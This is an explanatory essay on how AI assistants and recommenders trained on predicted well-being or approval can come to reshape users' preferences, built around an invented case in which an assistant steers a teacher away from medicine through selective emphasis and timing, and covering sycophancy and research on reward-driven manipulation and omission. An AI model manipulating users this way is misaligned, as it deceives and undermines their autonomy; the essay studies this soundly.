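# Preference manipulation by AI systems that optimise for predicted well-being

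## What the worry is and the terms it needs

Preference manipulation by AI systems is a problem in machine learning, economics and moral philosophy. Some companies that build systems to recommend videos, answer questions and give advice now say they want these systems to make users' lives go better. To build that aim into software, engineers need a numerical score, usually based on what users do or report, such as how they rate an answer, whether they come back, or how satisfied they say they are. But what people report depends partly on what they want, which can change. A system can therefore raise the score by helping a person get what she wants or by leading her to want something easier to get. The worry is that systems will often do the second, and that this will be hard to object to because the person keeps her options, feels in charge and is pleased with the result.

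### Ruth and her assistant

Ruth teaches biology at a secondary school and wants to become a doctor. (She and the numbers that follow are invented.) Most evenings she talks to an AI assistant about lesson plans, money, her mother and medical school. Every few months the company behind the assistant asks some of its users how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. The company has used the replies to build a model that predicts what any user would answer a few years from now, and it trains the assistant to raise that prediction.

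The model predicts that if someone like Ruth keeps pursuing medicine, she has a 30% chance of qualifying and reporting 8.5, and a 70% chance of failing and reporting 5.5, which averages 6.4. If she becomes head of science at her school, it predicts that she will report 6.0 if she still wishes she were a doctor and 7.6 if she no longer cares about medicine. Getting Ruth into the easier job with her ambition intact would therefore lower the assistant's score, so the whole gain comes from the change in what she wants.

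Over eight months the conversations come to favour teaching over medicine. When Ruth asks about the entrance exam, the assistant answers and adds how many applicants sit it twice. It answers her questions about medicine briskly, but responds warmly to her stories from the classroom and asks a follow-up question. It mentions the vacancy for head of science on the day a former pupil writes to thank her, and tuition fees at the end of a bad week. It tells her nothing false. In the spring she applies for the school post and gets it, and two years later she says, sincerely, that she is happier and glad she let medicine go.

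Most people who wanted to know whether Ruth chose freely would look for four signs, and all of them are there:

- Her options stayed open. She could have applied to medical school on any day of those eight months, and the assistant would have helped with the form.
- The decision was her own. Nobody told her which job to take.
- She felt in control. Ruth would describe the whole thing as thinking her future over with a well-informed friend. (Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency.)
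- She endorsed the outcome later, after two years of living with it.

These four signs make up the appearance of autonomy. Autonomy itself means governing one's life by one's own preferences and reasons, and thoughtful people disagree about whether Ruth still had it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the most similar published case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does this better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. Ruth's case is harder because she never gave an instruction for the assistant to disregard, and her new life is not obviously bad for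 her. Anyone who objects on her behalf has to object to the way her ambition changed.

### How a system comes to aim at well-being

Companies cannot train an AI system directly on how people's lives go. The outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, so developers train on plentiful signals instead. Engineers pick something measurable to stand in for well-being, fit a model that predicts this signal where they haven't measured it, and adjust the system until the predictions rise. When the signals are meant to track how well someone's life will go, the model's output is *predicted well-being*. An *approval signal*, a narrower term, is any sign that a person liked an output, such as a rating or a thumbs-up, that is used as a training target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) advises developers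 to draw their proxies from empirical research on well-being and to separate short-term from long-term preferences, which would give them a better proxy for well-being but not a direct measure of it.

Recommender systems have followed this path the longest. A recommender picks a few items to show each person from more than anyone could look through. YouTube has said that its engineers first treated a click as a sign of satisfaction, until they noticed that people click on misleading titles. In 2012 they added watch time, and views fell by 20% at once. Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching things they regret. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five. Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answer each viewer would have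 given. It checks the predictions against some real answers that it holds back. This tests how well the model predicts ratings, but not whether a viewer gives five stars because the system found her taste or because months of recommendations formed it. A current YouTube help page lists maximising long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the recommender's two goals, though the company also uses other criteria and demotes flat-earth videos however much their viewers like them.

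Chatbots get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect human judgements, typically by asking raters which of two answers is better, and fit a *reward model* to them. The reward model scores each answer, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that engineers can optimise it too far. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and others use tasks whose answers a program can verify, so they don't depend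 on human approval.

The best-known failure of an approval signal is *sycophancy*, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward signal. The small group who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, but it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

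A sycophantic assistant would have told Ruth that she was going to be a marvellous doctor. Hers did the reverse because it was scored on how her life would go later, not on how she felt in the moment. This matters because the usual remedy for sycophancy is to score assistants on longer-term outcomes. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) sets out the aim of helping users "thrive" and promises better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an opt-in mode optimised for outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards goals. Ruth's assistant would do well on both, since she has no regrets and has made excellent progress towards the goal she has now. But the proposal also requires the assistant to give its reasons when it pushes back and to let the user overrule it, and Ruth's assistant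 never pushed back openly.

In a post that PC Gamer reported in August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would be proud if users' life satisfaction rose over the years. He said it would be bad if they only thought they felt better while the product "unknowingly nudged" them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". Ruth meets his description of success. Whether she also meets his description of failure depends on whether we use the definition of well-being she held when she wanted to be a doctor or the one she holds as head of a science department.

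### Beliefs, choices and preferences

A *preference* here is whatever a person wants or ranks higher, from a passing wish to a settled value. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so economists often infer them from choices (*revealed* preferences) and philosophers more often ask people about them (*stated* preferences). Both methods have a problem when the system measuring preferences also affects them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises this problem for welfare economics, which often measures how well people are doing by whether their preferences are satisfied. An AI system can influence how those preferences form, and the measure is then no longer independent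 of what it is used to judge.

An assistant might have changed Ruth's beliefs, her choice or her preference. To tell these apart, suppose a medical school rings her tomorrow and offers a funded place. If she accepts with delight, only her beliefs had changed. She wanted medicine all along but had come to think her chances were poor or the cost too high. If she declines with regret because she has signed a contract, the assistant changed her choice. If she thanks the caller and goes back to her marking, her preference has changed. The example assumes this third case.

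Much of the older debate about influence concerned choices. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) defines a *nudge* as something that changes what people do without changing the options objectively available to them. For example, an employer can get more staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan by default and letting them opt out. Those who stay in may want exactly what they wanted before. Advocates defend nudges because they influence behaviour without forcing anyone. Franklin and colleagues reply that preferences often follow behaviour, so someone who steers people's behaviour will often change their preferences too. Ruth, for instance, could have come to like running a department simply by doing it for a year.

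*The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) observes that when a system learns repeatedly from its users, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the system has learned something about them, whether they have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Duration matters as well. In a preregistered study of 200 American adults, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people who reasoned about a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini moved towards a more personal focus than people given non-interactive AI material. The prompt that set up the chatbots did not mention values. The shift had receded by the next task. This is very different from what happened to Ruth, and it is some evidence that a single conversation does not change people lastingly. But even a temporary shift can affect a decision that someone makes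 only once, or cause them to miss a deadline.

People also have preferences about their preferences, or *meta-preferences*. A smoker may want not to want cigarettes. Some meta-preferences concern how a preference changes. Ruth might have been content to lose her ambition after a week of shadowing a doctor on a ward, but indignant at losing it to well-timed remarks about fees. A ban on all attempts to change people's preferences would therefore go too far. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to having their tastes changed, and that a good system would learn when they do. The system would have to learn this from patchy evidence, though, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that fitting a model to a poor estimate of what users would want on reflection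 could undermine the autonomy the method is meant to protect.

### Influence that nobody planned

Nothing so far settles whether anyone at the company meant Ruth to give up medicine. An education ministry might, for example, pay the company to keep teachers in their jobs, and an employee might write an instruction to that effect. This would be a familiar sort of manipulation with a new tool, and the remedy would start with the employee. In the example as told, however, nobody at the company has thought about teachers or doctors. They chose a score that sounds benevolent, and training the system to raise that score led it to steer Ruth away from medicine.

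*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this unplanned kind of influence. It traces the influence to training on human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation for a model to imitate, and to optimisation on human feedback such as clicks or approval. A recommender rewarded for watch time might do best by drawing viewers into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who similarly says that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "the user's mind", to increase its reward.

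Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. The system may never act on that incentive, because it has too little data or capacity, or because training settles on some other habit first. They reserve *intent* for systems whose behaviour is best understood as reasoning or planning towards an objective, and they add that none of this relieves designers of responsibility. The arithmetic in Ruth's case establishes only an incentive. There is some evidence that systems can learn to act on such incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback and found that they learned to leave out the bad consequences of risky choices, which no one had asked them to do.

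### Five views and four questions

People who have thought about cases like Ruth's fall roughly into five camps, though some belong to more than one.

- Optimisation rewards changing people: if a system's score depends on future satisfaction, and the system can affect what satisfies someone, training will tend to favour changing her.
- Well-being is what matters: if Ruth's life really is better, and she agrees that it is, little remains to complain of.
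- Choices must be a person's own: a life can go well by every measure and still lack something if its direction came from outside, in what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".
- Some influence is legitimate and some is manipulation: friends and teachers change what people want all the time, so everything turns on the means, and on whether they bypass a person's reason, trick her or put her under pressure.
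- The danger is overstated: the effects of real systems on real people are mostly small or short-lived, and the frightening cases are largely made up.

Much of their disagreement is about four questions. Does training on approval produce manipulation, or only give us reason to expect it? Can people tell when something has shaped their preferences? What changes when one system advises a billion people, rather than the few dozen a friend or careers teacher advises? And can better objectives, company rules or laws prevent the manipulation without preventing the help?

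## The view that optimisation rewards changing people

On this view, Ruth's case is ordinary. Some ambitions are easier to satisfy than others, and training pushes an assistant like hers to leave people with the easier ones. The pressure would disappear only if medicine were the highest-scoring ambition the assistant could give her, or if the process of changing her mind lowered the score by more than the new ambition raised it. It would be surprising if either condition held for every user of a popular product.

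The argument applies to well-intentioned goals as well as commercial ones. A company that maximises life satisfaction creates an incentive to change people, just as one that maximises clicks does.

### From feeds to simulations

Stuart Russell made the argument about click-maximising social media feeds in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, looked for the conditions under which a learning system would raise its score by changing the people it serves. Their simplest test involves no users. A program has to guess two random numbers that average zero, and it loses points for its errors, so the best guess in any single round is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other becomes less variable in the next round and therefore easier to guess. An ordinary learning program,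 which corrects its guesses a little after each round, doesn't exploit this effect and settles on zero. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that runs several copies of the program side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this layer, the programs could fail the test badly even though the measure of performance was the same, because copies that exploited the effect did better over time and survived.

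Krueger and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated news recommender, where the outer layer made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a routine change to the training method can increase such drift, but it doesn't measure how easily real readers change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a standard method could learn to change users' preferences without the outer layer. They used a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from a system's choices, through the things those choices affect, to its reward. If a route to reward passes through users' preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. They then trained a media recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each choice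 will eventually lead to. It learned to make recommendations that shifted its simulated users' preferences. According to Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, the recommender exploited the fact that the simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing political views, an effect that an earlier study had found among real social media users.

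*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared several recommenders on the same group of simulated users. One maximised engagement over the long run. Another, called *myopic*, optimised only for the user's next choice. A third recommended items at random, to approximate having no recommender. Under the random feed, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in one direction. The long-run recommender pushed nearly everyone's tastes to a single spot in the opposite direction, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. On a measure that penalises shifts outside limits the researchers considered safe, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a recommender they had trained to avoid such shifts.

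They suggest two reasons why some tastes yield more reward than others. There may be more content that suits them, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. Neither reason depends on whether the taste is good for the person who has it.

In all these simulations, people change because a researcher wrote a rule that makes them change. The results show that ordinary training methods can find and use such a rule when it exists. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

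### When the reward function can change

Even if we knew exactly how a system would affect someone's preferences, we would still have to decide which preferences it should serve. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant must override either her earlier preference or her current one. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a mathematical model for studying such cases, the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP).

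An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. That suits chess, where checkmate is worth as much on the fortieth move as on the tenth. In a DR-MDP the reward function can change, and the system's own actions can change it. The model has five parts:

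$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether Ruth has applied for the school post.
- $\Theta$ is the set of reward parameters a person might have. Each parameter $\theta$ stands for a state of mind.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action.
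- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to a step.

A state of mind here includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how someone scores a step, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't cleanly separate them. An assistant that merely misinformed Ruth about her chances would therefore also count as changing $\theta$.

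Because the same step can get different scores from different states of mind, the word "optimal" becomes ambiguous. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and for any one $\theta$ we can look for the policy with the highest expected total of $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best for every state of mind the person could reach. Someone then has to decide how to score a whole history of states, minds and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find serious flaws in all of them.

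The one that matters most here is *real-time reward*:

$$U_{RT}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The system scores each step by what the person thinks of it at the time, then adds up the scores over the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *optimisation horizon*. This looks fair, and it is close to what recommenders do when engineers train them by reinforcement learning on clicks, since each click reflects the person's preferences when she makes it.

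### Influence compared with what?

People's preferences change anyway, so we need something to compare a system's effect with. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction baseline*. They imagine a policy, $\pi_{noop}$, under which the system always does nothing, and they call the resulting course of the person's reward function its *natural evolution*. Writing $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of states of mind, a policy $\pi$ *influences* the person if

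$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{noop})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy does not influence her, the objective creates no such incentive.

The definition covers welcome as well as unwelcome influence, so a good maths tutor would satisfy it. Under it, a system also has an incentive to change people if the best way to raise the score happens to change them, even when the change contributes nothing to the score.

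It is hard to decide what "doing nothing" means. For a video site, it could mean a random feed, a list in date order, or no site at all. For Ruth's assistant, it could mean staying silent, or answering her questions about the entrance exam and adding nothing. If the baseline is only answering her questions, the remark about how many applicants sit the exam twice counts as influence if it changes what she wants. If the baseline is silence, almost any useful answer that changes what she wants counts too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to pin down in practice, and they think systems for which it is especially hard call for more caution.

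### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their central example has two states of mind and two actions. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, in which case he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, in which case he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while Bob the believer always wants to be shown them, even if he stopped believing.

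Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy video at −100. Once he becomes a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and a video at 100. A system that maximises real-time reward gets −100 for the first video, because Bob still has his ordinary preferences when it arrives, and 100 for every later one, because he is then a believer.

| Steps counted | Show a video at every step | Do nothing at every step |
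|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Over one or two steps, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. Over three or more, it is to show him videos that turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and its advantage grows by 90 with each further step. After ten steps, the videos total 800 and doing nothing totals 100. If ordinary Bob scores all three steps, the videos total −300 and doing nothing totals 30. If Bob the conspiracy theorist scores all three, the videos total 300 and doing nothing totals −300. Each version of Bob clearly prefers a different policy, so no policy satisfies both.

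Ruth's assistant doesn't even lose points at the start. The company scores it on what she will report in a few years, so what she would have thought of its methods during those eight months doesn't affect its score. If we score Bob's case the same way, by his state of mind at the end, a single video earns 100 and a single step of doing nothing earns 10, so influencing him scores higher from the first step.

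Carroll and colleagues assign exactly the same numbers to a much more benign example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would side with energetic Diana and with ordinary Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so whatever makes Bob's case worse has to come from outside the model.

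### A more general result

Bob is a single invented example, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers a whole class of cases. It applies to a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with exactly two states of mind, the original $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta_\Delta$. The person can reach the changed state only through a particular influence action, which is available in some state the system can reach, and she can't change back.

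Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from world state $s$ and state of mind $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'_\Delta$ the state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. Theorem 1 says that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

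for some positive $\epsilon$, then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

If the changed person scores higher on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that optimises over a long enough horizon does best by changing her. In the proof, the loss from making the change is fixed while the benefit keeps accumulating, so a lead of $\epsilon$ per step eventually exceeds the loss, however large.

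The theorem's conditions are restrictive, since real people have more than two states of mind, change partly by chance, and often change back. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the videos stop, but the table shows the same result for him directly. The theorem also doesn't indicate how long "sufficiently long" is. Finally, it assumes that distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Many real systems discount future rewards, so later gains might not make up for the initial loss.

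Whether influencing a person ever raises the total score depends on whether the changed person scores higher, step after step, than the original person would have. The size of the initial loss affects how long the increase takes to appear.

### How far ahead a system counts

The obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon over which systems count reward. This rules out some kinds of influence altogether. If it takes fifty steps to get someone addicted to a feed, a system that trains on ten-step episodes can never complete the plan and learn that it works. Even when influence is possible, a short horizon can mean that it brings no net gain in reward, as Bob's table shows for horizons of one and two steps.

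But some influence raises the score immediately. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. The clickbait scores higher at that moment because she clicks, but it also leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so she scores later steps lower. A system that optimises only one step ahead picks the clickbait because it ignores those later scores, while one that optimises further ahead picks the news. The incentive to influence her is therefore present even at the shortest horizon, and here a longer one removes it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

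A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to raise the total reward, but it also brings their later losses into the calculation. These effects can work against each other in the same case. In one worked example, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards become negative. At a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. From two to five steps it can, but it would earn less than by doing nothing. From six to fifteen steps influence is the best policy, and from sixteen it again earns less than doing nothing. An engineer who lengthened the horizon from five to ten to get rid of clickbait could therefore make a slower kind of influence worthwhile.

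It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. Suppose a video site always recommends whatever its model predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining the model on the results. Each choice looks short-sighted, but Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as full long-term optimisation. They add that poor predictions, changing audiences and the filters that real sites apply may weaken the effect.

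They conclude that we should judge the horizon of such a system by the longest-range measure it optimises. The same reasoning applies to the plan to replace thumbs-up ratings with measures of how people's lives go. Ruth's assistant writes one reply at a time, but its score is a prediction of her satisfaction years from now, so by this standard its horizon could be years long.

### What training finds

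The DR-MDP analysis concerns the best possible policy, and critics can fairly object that training doesn't produce it. A recommender might never try the sequence of videos that converts Bob, or might try it too rarely to learn that it increases reward.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between revealing an incentive and pursuing it. An incentive is *revealed*, rather than hidden, if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does so. If the company had trained its assistant only on ratings that users gave within the hour, an incentive to reshape the teacher's ambition to become a doctor over eight months would probably have stayed hidden. A model that predicts her satisfaction years ahead can reveal that incentive if it has learned that teachers who stop wanting to be doctors report higher scores. Whether the assistant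 pursues it depends on how well training works.

The objection therefore limits the argument to a claim about the direction of the pressure, with very little about the size of the effect. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. But the gap between training and the optimum is not a safeguard, because engineers are working to close it. The random-number test also shows that a hidden incentive can become apparent after a change that does not seem to give the system a new goal. Experiments on language models are better evidence about today's assistants than results from a two-state model.

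### Where the numbers come from

Another objection is that the result in Bob's example depends on invented numbers. Carroll and colleagues agree that the example's ambiguity depends on the values they chose. If the first video gave a reward of −1,000 instead of −100, influencing Bob would still produce more total reward than doing nothing from the thirteenth step onward. If each later video gave 11 instead of 100, this would happen from the 112th step. If each gave 10, the same as doing nothing did before, it would never happen. The result therefore holds under large changes to the initial penalty, but only if Bob is easier to please as a believer than he was before. Whether real people resemble Bob in this respect is a factual question, and the answer surely varies from one preference to another.

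A subtler version of the complaint is that Bob's opening score of −100 can't be right. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should dread a lifetime of it more than an afternoon, so the score should fall as the horizon lengthens, until influencing him is no longer optimal. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob the believer could raise his scores in the same way, and the two Bobs could keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's indefinitely. They also say the numbers are meant to be the kind a system would learn by asking a person, in each state of mind, to rate possible outcomes. This second reply seems better, because a system optimises the scores it has learned and so can have an incentive to influence Bob even if those scores misstate what his life is worth to him.

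In their oddest example, the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing throughout earns 50, while influencing the person until the last step and then stopping earns 185. The system earns more through influence because the changed person gives both actions higher scores.

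We can add those marks together only if we assume that a point the person gives before the change is worth the same as a point they give after it. Philosophers and economists dispute this assumption. But anyone who accepts it, and who thinks the higher marks mean the person's life is really going better, can reply that the system has benefited them.

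## The view that well-being is what matters

Many people find the complaint on Ruth's behalf perverse. She likes her job, she reports a better life than she would probably have had if she had applied to medical school, and she doesn't want her old ambition back. Anyone who thinks the assistant harmed her has to explain what the harm was.

People who press this point think that what matters about a life is how well it goes for the person living it. Some accept *welfarism*, the stronger claim that nothing else has value in itself. They add that Ruth's ambition also came from somewhere, perhaps a television drama or a proud grandmother, and that nobody asked for her consent then either. If the assistant had kept quiet, those influences would have kept steering her, along with feeds and advertisements built to maximise clicks. Since something will shape what she wants, they would prefer a process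 aimed at her good.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, which disagree about whether the change was good for Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines *hedonism* as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the change was good for Ruth if it made her life more pleasant overall, including the months when the assistant was dampening her hopes. The company's predictions suggest that it did, but a rating from 0 to 10 is a judgement about a life, and a person can judge their life a success even if it isn't very pleasant.

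*Desire theories* say that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The simplest version counts only present desires, so it implies one answer on the day Ruth first asks about the entrance exam and the opposite answer two years later. Another version adds up satisfied desires over a whole life, much as real-time reward adds up scores from successive states of mind, and it has a similar problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but produces a powerful craving for itself every morning. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day, so a simple count implies that the drug makes her life better, which is hard to believe.

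Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. This explains why we should refuse Parfit's drug, since most of us want not to be addicts. But Ruth has had two such desires, one after the other, so the theory needs a further rule to choose between them. Other desire theorists ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. If a fully informed Ruth would have picked medicine, the assistant led her away from what was best for her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even on this version, people benefit only from satisfying desires they actually have. Now that Ruth has lost interest in medicine, giving her a place at medical school would do her no good and could not repair the damage.

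*Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and not just because people enjoy or want them. A science department can offer plenty of friendship and knowledge. Some theorists also list autonomy, which makes living one's own life in an informed and reflective way part of living well. They can say that Ruth lost something and still conclude that she gained more. Critics object that these theories count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which something on the list is good for a person only if they also enjoy or want it. This view gives a benevolent system one more reason to change people, because teaching a recluse to enjoy company would make friendship good for him.

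None of these theories of well-being determines what anyone may do. Someone can hold a demanding view of the good life and still think all interference with how others live is wrong. To conclude that the assistant did nothing wrong because Ruth is better off, one has to assume welfarism or something close to it, and many critics reject that step.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers were debating a similar problem well before people took career advice from chatbots. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and that the order affects what people eat. Since no arrangement is neutral, they say, the manager may as well choose one that leaves customers better off, as long as customers can still buy whatever they like. To keep the manager from imposing her own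 idea of what is good for customers, they add that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

The argument partly applies to chatbots. Any answer to a question about medical school has a tone and a length and puts some facts first, so Ruth's assistant was bound to have some effect on what she wanted. But a cafeteria manager who must put something at the front of the counter doesn't have to study each customer and choose the display most likely to change their tastes. Likewise, the company didn't have to train the assistant on a score that rose when Ruth's ambition faded.

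Sunstein's criterion works best when people already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and is glad of text messages reminding him to take his pills. The criterion is nearly as easy to apply to people who want help against their own impulses, such as Ted, who has been trying to give up smoking and finally stops because of gruesome pictures on the packets. When Sunstein asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said yes. The economist Robert Sugden, whose earlier paper Sunstein was answering, thinks the question was very easy to say yes to. It also began "Many people believe", which he calls a classic nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the button that lets customers of one British betting firm lock their own accounts.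 The firm had 2.7 million online users and about 3,000 lockings a week.

The criterion has a problem when a nudge changes the preferences of the person judging it. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with thin coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that too. In another of his examples, Jonathan did have a preference beforehand, because he enjoyed phoning friends while he drove. After seeing some vivid warnings he stopped, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Ruth is more like Jonathan than Mary, because she began with a clear preference and lost it.

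Mary will judge herself better off whichever plan she gets. Sunstein concludes that in such cases "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", so someone has to ask directly which outcome makes people's lives go better. He still thinks the criterion is useful, because it rules out results that people dislike afterwards. It would rule out leaving Ruth in the school job, full of regret and with her ambition intact, but Ruth would meet it as either a contented teacher or a contented doctor. Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

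Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that the judgement can't serve even this limited purpose. One of Sunstein's other characters, Thomas, is seriously ill and agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Sugden suggests that Thomas might read a website stressing the risks shortly before the operation, and wish he had decided otherwise. If his judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. Thaler and Sunstein could look for the preferences he would have without errors or missing information, but Sugden doubts that people have such stable underlying preferences. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* agrees that people construct preferences when they face a choice, and defends nudging by a different standard.

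Sugden's point about instability is weaker in Ruth's case, since she has been content for two years and might remain so whatever she reads. His point about circularity still applies, because her contentment shows that the new preference is settled but can't show that she was right to acquire it.

Defenders of nudging don't rely only on the fact that it forces nobody. *Misconceptions about nudges* argues that reminders, warnings and calorie labels also put people in a better position to choose. It's hard to see how mentioning tuition fees at the end of a bad week did that for Ruth. (Whether such nudges are manipulative is a separate dispute.)

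### A mode built for the long run

For chatbots, the most developed proposal of this kind is the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer. They start from the harm that chatbots already do by pleasing people. Suppose a woman keeps asking an assistant about someone who sends her mixed romantic signals, and it always tells her that he is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and would score well with a rater. Over several weeks, though, the answers can delay an honest look at her situation, and rating them one at a time won't reveal this. Anderson and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophantic models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

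They would keep approval training for jobs such as coding and summarising. For personal advice, companies would train and test the new mode on what happens days, weeks or longer after a conversation. The user would choose a role for the assistant: a *concierge* does what she asks, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her when it matters. When the assistant disagreed with her, it would have to give reasons based on the evidence or on goals she had stated, and she could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. The company would disclose what each mode optimises and repeat its tests after every major update.

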